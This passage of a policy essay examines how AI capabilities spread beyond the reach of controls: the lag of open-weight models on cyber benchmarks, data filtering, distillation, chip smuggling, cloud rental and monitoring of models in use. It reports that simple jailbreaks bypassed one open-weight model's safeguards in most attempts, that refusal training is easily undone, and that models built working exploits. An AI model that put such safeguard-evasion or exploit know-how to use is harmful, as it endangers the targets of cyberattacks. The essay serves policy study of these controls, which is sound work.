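The shutdown gave customers a reason to want models that no government could switch off by letter. A manager at the software-security company Black Duck told ITPro, in *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, that security leaders around the world had become wary of hosted models that could disappear from the market. European politicians called Washington's power a "kill switch" and renewed their demands for AI that Europe controls. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown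 as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI.

These are statements of concern, and nobody seems to have published figures showing that customers left. Even a fall in Anthropic's sales would be hard to attribute to the shutdown, because competitors release new models every few weeks. A better test would track businesses that used Fable 5 and similar businesses that never had, before and after June, and compare how many in each group moved work to open-weight models.

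Few customers probably left in the short term. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone had built much on it, and most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. Moving to OpenAI would not have protected them, since the government was restricting OpenAI's newest model too. Fishman's account suggests that countries that kept using the dollar after 2022 were in the same position. Open-weight models are not exposed in this way, but customers who wanted the most capable model would have had to accept a weaker one.

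Customers can keep using a platform while preparing to leave it, much as China built a payment system that it could expand in an emergency. Months before the shutdown, Mistral, a French AI company, had begun developing its own security model after European banks failed to get access to the first version of Mythos. Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to find every tool that depended on a frontier model and to consider how they would reroute the work. A business that has done this and has tested an open-weight model as its backup will find it much easier to switch the next time a hosted model becomes unavailable.

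## Open-weight models and the shrinking lead of hosted ones

Businesses keep open-weight models as backups because nobody can take them away, and people who want help breaking into computers can rely on them for the same reason. Providers' controls therefore restrict a dangerous capability only until someone releases an open-weight model that has it, which has recently taken only months.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

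When Anthropic trained a better classifier for Fable 5 in June, the new classifier applied to every user as soon as the model came back online. A developer that has published its weights can't impose a new safeguard on every user. It can release a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep a copy, as people did with the image models that Civitai banned.

When a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor use, run classifiers on every request, ban users and withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. The model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often undo that training easily.

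Some developers build only weak safeguards into their models to begin with. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of earlier open-weight models.

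Lawful users also value the developer's lack of control over a published model, because they can run it privately and adapt it to their work. The developer has control only before publication, when it decides whether to release the weights and what to leave out of the training.

### Measuring the lag

The diffusion lag depends on which ability researchers measure and what they count as catching up.

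AISI measured this lead in computer security with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally take a specialist with over ten years' experience. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a hosted model with a similar success rate and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The second kind of test was a simulated company network, where a model had to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives this result less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

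The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best hosted model was not significantly better. This standard is generous, because an open-weight model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the simulations that Epoch AI uses to allow for uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI also has a separate score for computer security, which Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

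*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When a model's weights become public, Raschka checks how much earlier a hosted model that scored at least as high first became publicly available. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR, which estimates how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time the task takes a person.

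| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short security tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best on each day | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Several | About 4.4 months |
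| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Raschka's two figures for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro are both correct. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives. The figure at release measures how long a capability took to spread, and the later one measures how far the best open-weight model now trails hosted ones.

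The lead of hosted models has not shrunk on every measure. It did narrow on AISI's tests, from an earlier lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing body, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest hosted American models.

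The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant. If the length of task that hosted models can handle doubles every d months, and open-weight models are L months behind, hosted models can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long. Mozilla estimates that hosted models' doubling time is 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, the ratio is 1.74. If the doubling time fell to 3.5 months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 2.4, which could make a provider's lead more valuable.

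### Why the real gap may be longer or shorter

Developers can tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers plausibly do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Open-weight models were 4–6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on the private ones. For anyone worried about misuse, the private figure is probably the better guide to how well the models handle unfamiliar problems.

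The published lags also start from the day a hosted model becomes public. The company may have had it for months, and sometimes it never releases its best model. Epoch AI's average lag of four months also depends on a generous standard, and rises to six months if an open-weight model has to score higher outright.

Other problems have the opposite effect and understate what an attacker could do with open-weight models. AISI did not try to get the most out of these models, whereas a determined user could adapt one to a single kind of attack. Attempts with them also cost less. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could run V4-Pro about 70 times, although repetition won't help if the model can never complete a necessary step.

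Capability scores also don't account for what a provider would refuse to do. Fable 5 hands many security requests to a weaker model, so a criminal can't get Fable 5's full ability without a jailbreak. An open-weight model becomes the criminal's best option once it beats the help they could actually get from a hosted one. Hosted models may therefore lose their lead for misuse before benchmarks show that open-weight models have caught up.

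### An April capability, checked in the autumn

If AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag applies, a cyber capability that a hosted model first showed in April 2026 should have appeared in an open-weight model between August and November.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system.

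GLM-5.3 came out in August, at the start of the predicted period. On 17 September, CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues, who reported twelve days later that it too could build complete exploits on its own. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) described it as close to Mythos Preview. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI got GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

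GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on thirteen multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though behind the leading models.

So the prediction looks about right for building exploits, but too early for open-weight models to match everything else Mythos Preview could do. Barry's estimate of six to seven months is harder to interpret because it depends on the date one counts back from. Starting from the estimate's publication in mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, about when Mythos Preview appeared, while starting from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before it appeared. The comparison with Mythos Preview also comes from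 Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in warning people about a free competitor.

The calculation makes some large assumptions. It counts from April, although Anthropic must have had the capability privately before then. It assumes that a company able to match Mythos Preview would also publish the weights. And it applies a lag measured before an unusually large jump to the jump itself, which AISI specifically warned against. One success doesn't make the method reliable. Still, a government that restricted this capability at hosted providers in April could have counted on only a few months for defenders to prepare.

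### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot took the unusual step of removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, saying that it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do.

It also published an estimate of what the removal achieved. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

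| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version still scored 47.7 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, compared with 57.2 for the unfiltered version, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot's main stated aim was more modest than making the model safe, and by its own figures it met that aim, because V4.1-Flash scored higher.

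That also limits the benefit to the public. Anyone who cared about the difference could download V4.1-Flash for free instead, and the only inconvenience would be switching. The removal would benefit the public more if every open-weight developer made similar cuts.

Moonshot wrote and ran the test, and Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement is a launch post rather than a technical report. But Moonshot had little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. It is unclear how well the cut will last. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training added. The cut can only have affected that added training, because K3 had already learned whatever was in its original data. Users can train the model further, and Moonshot has not shown how much of the missing ability they could restore.

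### What a filter can keep out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a more thorough version of the idea by training models from scratch on data filtered to remove documents with information relevant to biological weapons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as before on unrelated subjects. More importantly, filtering held up far better than conventional safeguards when the researchers tried to teach the information back, using up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model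 the knowledge itself.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance after a search tool found it. Filtering is therefore more effective against a novice who doesn't know what to look for than against an expert with the right papers. It's also unclear how well the results apply to a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the filtered models. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

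Filtering is likely to work worse for hacking than for biological weapons. Some of the knowledge needed to make a pathogen more dangerous is specialised and appears in relatively few documents. Finding flaws in software takes the same skills as writing and repairing code, and a developer can't remove those skills without ruining the model's ability to program. This overlap probably explains much of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81%.

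### Why the leaders keep getting there first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why small developers will not necessarily catch up with large ones, even if computing keeps getting cheaper. Better chips and training methods reduce the cost of reaching any given level of performance. This has two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford a capability that used to be expensive. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leaders, can get better performance for the same money.

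Suppose that training a model with some capability costs $100 million and that the cost halves every year. After three years it is $12.5 million, so many more companies can afford it. But a leader that still spends $100 million gets the equivalent of eight times as much computing as before. It will probably have found new capabilities, which the smaller companies will reach later.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should watch the largest developers closely, because new dangers are likely to appear there first, and should also prepare for the same capabilities to become widespread. On this account, control over a few providers can give governments early warning with each new generation of models and restrict access to new capabilities, but only until those capabilities become available elsewhere.

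Open-weight releases speed up the access effect considerably. In the example, a company that wants the capability after three years still has to spend $12.5 million on training. If somebody publishes a model with that capability, everyone else pays only for the computing needed to run it.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can also save money by distillation, which means sending a strong model many questions and training another model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but doing it with a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

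In its February 2026 accusation, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar allegations against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress that month.

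DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. It denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's answers but acknowledged that the web pages it used for its base model contained some AI-written text. Critics of Anthropic replied that the company had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. They may be right to call Anthropic hypocritical, but the settlement has no bearing on whether the copying took place.

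The effect on the diffusion lag is hard to estimate because the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a company's model improved. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, attributes Kimi K3 to ordinary progress in data, algorithms and training tools by a company with far fewer resources than its American rivals. If that is right, blocking distillation would lengthen the lag somewhat but wouldn't restore a lead of years. Providers still have a strong commercial incentive to block it, unlike in most cases where governments want them to refuse customers. But the customers are hard to recognise because a question sent for distillation can look exactly like any other.

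### Who can run three trillion parameters?

Some people think open weights end provider-based control because a provider can't refuse requests it never receives. Others argue that the most capable open-weight models are so large that most people will have to run them on someone else's computers, and the owners of those computers can still act as gatekeepers.

A rough calculation supports the second view for now. If Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are heavily compressed, to half a byte each, the file is about 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take at least 18 of them, at a cost of several hundred thousand dollars. A criminal gang might be able to afford that, but most individuals would rent the chips or pay a company that already runs the model.

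A company that hosts open-weight models can see users' requests, and it could use classifiers and ban customers much as Anthropic does. Epoch AI's test records list two American hosts, Together and Fireworks, that run models from Moonshot and Z.ai. But such a host has no special lead, because any other company with enough chips can offer the same model, including one in a country that doesn't require checks. A user who rents servers from a cloud provider and runs the model there reveals even less to the provider than one who sends requests to a host.

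The size barrier also falls with time. A study from August 2025, summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best AI within a year. If that continues, the need for a host will keep a control effective for some months longer. This helps most just after a large model comes out, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

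### Can the United States restrict publication?

Mozilla says that Washington debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks reportedly covers certain hosted models but not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Export controls would be an awkward way to impose such a ban, because American rules generally exempt software and technology published without restrictions on sharing. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced hosted models, but the rule exempted published weights, and the department abandoned it that May before companies had to comply. The department can make exceptions for published material, and since 2020 it has controlled certain computer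 files for making guns even when people post them online. It could write a similar exception for dangerous models, but the rule would be of little use unless it stopped the first publication.

A ban would also face a First Amendment challenge. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before posting encryption source code, because programmers use such code to express ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

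This reasoning applies less clearly to model weights, because nobody can learn an idea from billions of numbers the way a programmer can from source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The government would rely heavily on that case. Developers could answer that researchers study published weights to understand how models work, and that a licence requirement lets officials suppress a publication before any court has examined it. A ban limited to models that had failed a specific test would be easier to defend than one based on size alone.

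Even if Congress could lawfully ban every American open-weight release, the best model available for download would currently be unaffected. By Raschka's measure, that model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind hosted models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

That supports the argument for more American open-weight models. Universities and companies will build on the best model they can get, and if it is Chinese, they depend on its developers' choices about training and safeguards. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models partly for this reason. An American developer could also filter its training data and let CAISI test the model before release. But these precautions would do little to prevent misuse as long as a more capable Chinese model that lacked them was free to download. If American open-weight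 models became more capable than the Chinese ones, they would shorten the lag between hosted and open-weight models.

Supporters also expect defenders to benefit. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right, since a company like Hugging Face has the staff to use a new model quickly, but many of the most likely victims don't.

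### The publishers could stop

Very few companies can train an open-weight model that comes close to the best hosted ones. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important releases, which lists four from February to August 2026, three from Z.ai and one from Moonshot. Until they release a model's weights, these companies are chokepoints themselves, and China's government is best placed to use them.

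Beijing has reasons not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Free models attract users worldwide to Chinese companies and put pressure on American competitors' prices. But Beijing also has a reason to restrict them, because criminals can use a published model against Chinese banks and hospitals as easily as against foreign ones. It could do so through its list of technologies that companies may not export without permission. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to that list, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

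The companies may withhold the weights of their best models for commercial reasons before any official tells them to. A company can attract developers by giving away its second-best models and still charge for its best one. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights. Alibaba claimed that the model rivals the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. It had already offered an earlier top model, Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service in September 2025, according to Epoch AI's records.

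If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all did the same, new capabilities would stay with hosted providers for about three months longer, unless American developers sped up to fill the gap. Raschka's figure for the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93 if no Chinese open-weight models had existed on 3 December. The models already published would remain available, and people could keep improving them.

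## Advanced chips and rented computing across borders

Anyone can copy Kimi K3.1 Pro now that Moonshot has published it, but Moonshot needed a large number of advanced chips to train it, and those are physical goods. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. For most of that time, Chinese companies could still rent them in countries such as Malaysia.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

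Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC needs machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make almost all the fast memory these chips use. A country would need many years and an enormous amount of money to replace this whole supply chain.

Chips are also physical goods that someone has to ship and install, and a large data centre of them can use as much electricity as a city. Unlike a leaked model, which stays available indefinitely, a chip becomes outdated within a few years, so a smuggler's customers soon need another shipment.

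Regulators can define the chips they want to control by measuring their performance. American rules use "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

### Four years of changing limits

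The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, has changed the rules repeatedly, and companies have adapted each time.

| Date | Change in American rules | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above set limits on performance and on the speed of links between chips | Nvidia sold China the H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits that covered the H800 | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 for China |
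| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, with limits on sales to most of the world | The new administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Smuggling grew; the United States relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval of sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip | Chinese companies could apply to buy far better chips than the H20 |
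| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for sales to five more countries | Companies delayed or cancelled cloud deals |

The Diffusion Rule was the most direct attempt to stop jurisdiction shopping. JD Supra lists 17 foreign destinations with easier terms, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Most other countries faced caps, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes an exception that let each buyer import roughly 1,700 advanced chips a year. American companies and allied governments protested, and the administration abandoned the rule before it could be tested against smuggling.

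The January 2026 rule then loosened sales to China itself. President Trump had approved H200 sales in return for a 25% payment, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, an American laboratory must test samples, and applicants must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. That would give Chinese AI companies about four times as many as China could make that year, after adjusting for the chips' computing power.

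### Resale, subsidiaries and rental

Chinese companies have reportedly obtained restricted computing in three main ways. One is resale, in which a company in a country that may import US-controlled chips buys them and intermediaries send them on to China. Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips, so sellers there can advertise fairly openly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for them on three Chinese online marketplaces.

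A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary in another country. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the United States has required licences for such sales since November 2023. But after the administration gave up on the Diffusion Rule, companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. BIS (2026) published guidance on 31 May confirming that the licence requirement for subsidiaries still did.

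Renting chips abroad was simpler than smuggling them because the chips never had to enter China or belong to a Chinese company. It was also generally within the rules, whereas smugglers risk prison. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called renting "a path of least resistance". The researcher Lennart Heim said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the Diffusion Rule, that people can use AI chips without having the computer in their basement.

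### How many chips got through

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, so a newer B200 counts as about two and a half H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling up to the end of 2025 by two methods. One adds up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations, discounts doubtful allegations and assumes that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public. The other multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

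The first method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be about a third of all the computing power in China. The two methods are less independent than they seem, because both use some of the same news reports. The detection rate is also largely a guess, based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud.

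Trade records give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This is a large gap in exactly the goods smugglers want, although trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis says restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to 1 million chips. Epoch AI estimated 466,000 actual chips by the end of 2025, so the two figures are compatible if smuggling continued at a high rate in 2026.

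Much less is known about rented computing. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish the figure and apparently don't give it to the government. The true amount is probably near the bottom of that range. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two analysts estimate China's total, including foreign clouds. One counted chips and got 2.7 million, and the other estimated how much computing Chinese AI services need and got 2.8 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 1.2 million came from legal purchases and Chinese factories. Subtracting those and the 660,000 smuggled chips from the total leaves roughly 900,000. This mixes estimates made in different ways, but it suggests that renting supplied at least as much computing as smuggling did.

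### What prosecutors have found

In the largest American case, prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, with sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed servers on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. Smaller cases include Hao Global, where a plea deal describes about 1,800 chips believed to have reached China, and Janford Realtor, a Florida company accused of exporting 400 chips.

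Other countries have prosecuted too. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about where servers would go. Epoch AI values the hardware in those cases at $390 million.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows that a seller can struggle to track its chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may not have gone to China, and nobody has proved in court that they did. House Democrats have asked for records on whether American officials mishandled an investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

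Physical inspection helps only while the inspectors are there. One $120 million order was large enough that Nvidia's staff had to visit to check that the servers were properly installed, yet Epoch AI still lists it among the alleged diversions. Prosecution comes late, as in the poker cases, and the buyers may have been using the chips for a year by the time an indictment appears.

### Closing the rental route

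The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of restricted technology over a network if the secretary decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to the banking committee, where PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still lists it.

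In November the administration issued a new rule without waiting for the Senate. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The rule does not ban remote access itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" computing at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one. Operators who already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

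That threat matters because data centres need new chips every few years. But a supplier has to know about the prohibited use, and a customer can hide its ownership. The rule also appears to cover only chips outside the United States, since selling a chip to a data centre in Virginia is not an export. If so, controlling a Chinese company's use of that data centre would still require something like the Remote Access Security Act.

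The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

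The early effects look large. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled by early December, and reported that Nvidia had told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. But a company that delays a contract for two weeks may still sign it once it gets a licence. It is too early to tell how much Chinese demand will move to smaller clouds, hidden owners or domestic data centres.

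### What a cloud company can check

The most detailed case for using clouds as gatekeepers comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They propose four jobs for companies that supply large amounts of computing:

- Securers protect models and customers' data from theft.
- Record-keepers log who used how much computing.
- Verifiers check customers' identities and some of what customers report about their work.
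- Enforcers refuse or withdraw computing when a customer breaks the rules.

Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary information for billing. They can probably also distinguish a large training run from ordinary use of a model by how the hardware behaves. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 100 days and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. The company can calculate this without reading the customer's data.

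Without access to a customer's code and data, a cloud provider can't see what the training data contains or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that special hardware could eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing everything else. Some of the largest AI developers own their data centres or work closely with the companies that do, so a provider might have to report on itself or its most valuable partner.

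In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report any who trained very capable models. President Biden had called for the rule in his executive order on AI, and President Trump revoked that order a year after the proposal. The proposal also relied on an order from Trump's first term, so the revocation did not strictly end it, but the department does not appear to have finished the rule. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, is less demanding and would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a know-your-customer scheme the government can't even find out how Chinese companies get around its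 existing rules.

Rules on identifying customers vary outside the United States. Since 2022, India has required data centres, cloud providers and VPN companies to record customers' verified names and addresses and their reason for using the service, and to keep the records for at least five years. Several large VPN companies responded by moving their servers out of India. China requires real-name registration for many online services. The EU's AI Act places its duties on developers and does not require cloud providers to identify everyone who rents chips. The American rule of November 2026 may do more to spread customer checks than other countries' own laws, because foreign data centres that want Nvidia chips now have to investigate who owns their customers.

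### Needing fewer restricted chips

Even a perfectly enforced limit on chips weakens as developers do more with each chip. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. Meta had used 30.8 million on H100s for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, and V3 matched or beat it on most tests. The H800 has the same basic speed as the H100, so DeepSeek used about a tenth of the computing. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the gap is still large. Using a standard approximation, V3's training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

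Chinese chips have made a much smaller difference so far. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million processors to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. A shortage of fast memory limits Chinese production, so a domestic supplier of that memory could make Chinese chips more important within a few years.

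Developers can also spread training over many sites, none of which needs to be very large. Normally the chips exchange results after every small step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, each exchange sends about 20 gigabytes, which would take 160 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection. If each site works alone for 100 steps before sharing its changes, the average delay falls to 1.6 seconds a step, although training may be slightly less efficient.

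The American company Prime Intellect used a similar method in 2024 to train a model of that size on chips across three continents. The training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly one-fiftieth as many as DeepSeek V3 required. Later runs may have been much larger, but this one was too small to threaten controls aimed at the most capable models. The November rule also accounts for the method by adding together data centres that work as a single system. An operator could have trouble applying that provision when a customer rents the other sites from different companies and doesn't mention them.

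### Watching models in use

A developer can also improve an existing model's answers by giving it more computing each time someone uses it, for instance by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model trained with 10^24 operations, given enough extra computing during use, might reach a capability that would normally need 10^26. The example does not establish that this hundredfold saving in training is typical. Legal thresholds like the EU's count only the computing used in training.

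Running a model is also easier to spread across data centres than training one, because separate copies don't need to exchange results constantly. Kimi K3 fits on about 18 H100s in compressed form, so a data centre just below the November threshold could run about 40 copies. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to respond to the rule by training models at home and serving users from data centres abroad.

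Ansari examines 20 ways to govern a model at the point of use, including monitoring requests, proving which model a server is running and blocking prohibited activity. Cloud and AI companies already sell or use the basic technology for 15 of them, so regulators would not have to wait for new inventions. Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second person checked seven of them and gave five the same rating.

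These methods work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None is adequate against a government that runs the model itself and wants to deceive inspectors. A cloud provider's filters still work after someone removes an open-weight model's built-in safeguards, but not when the model runs on a private computer.

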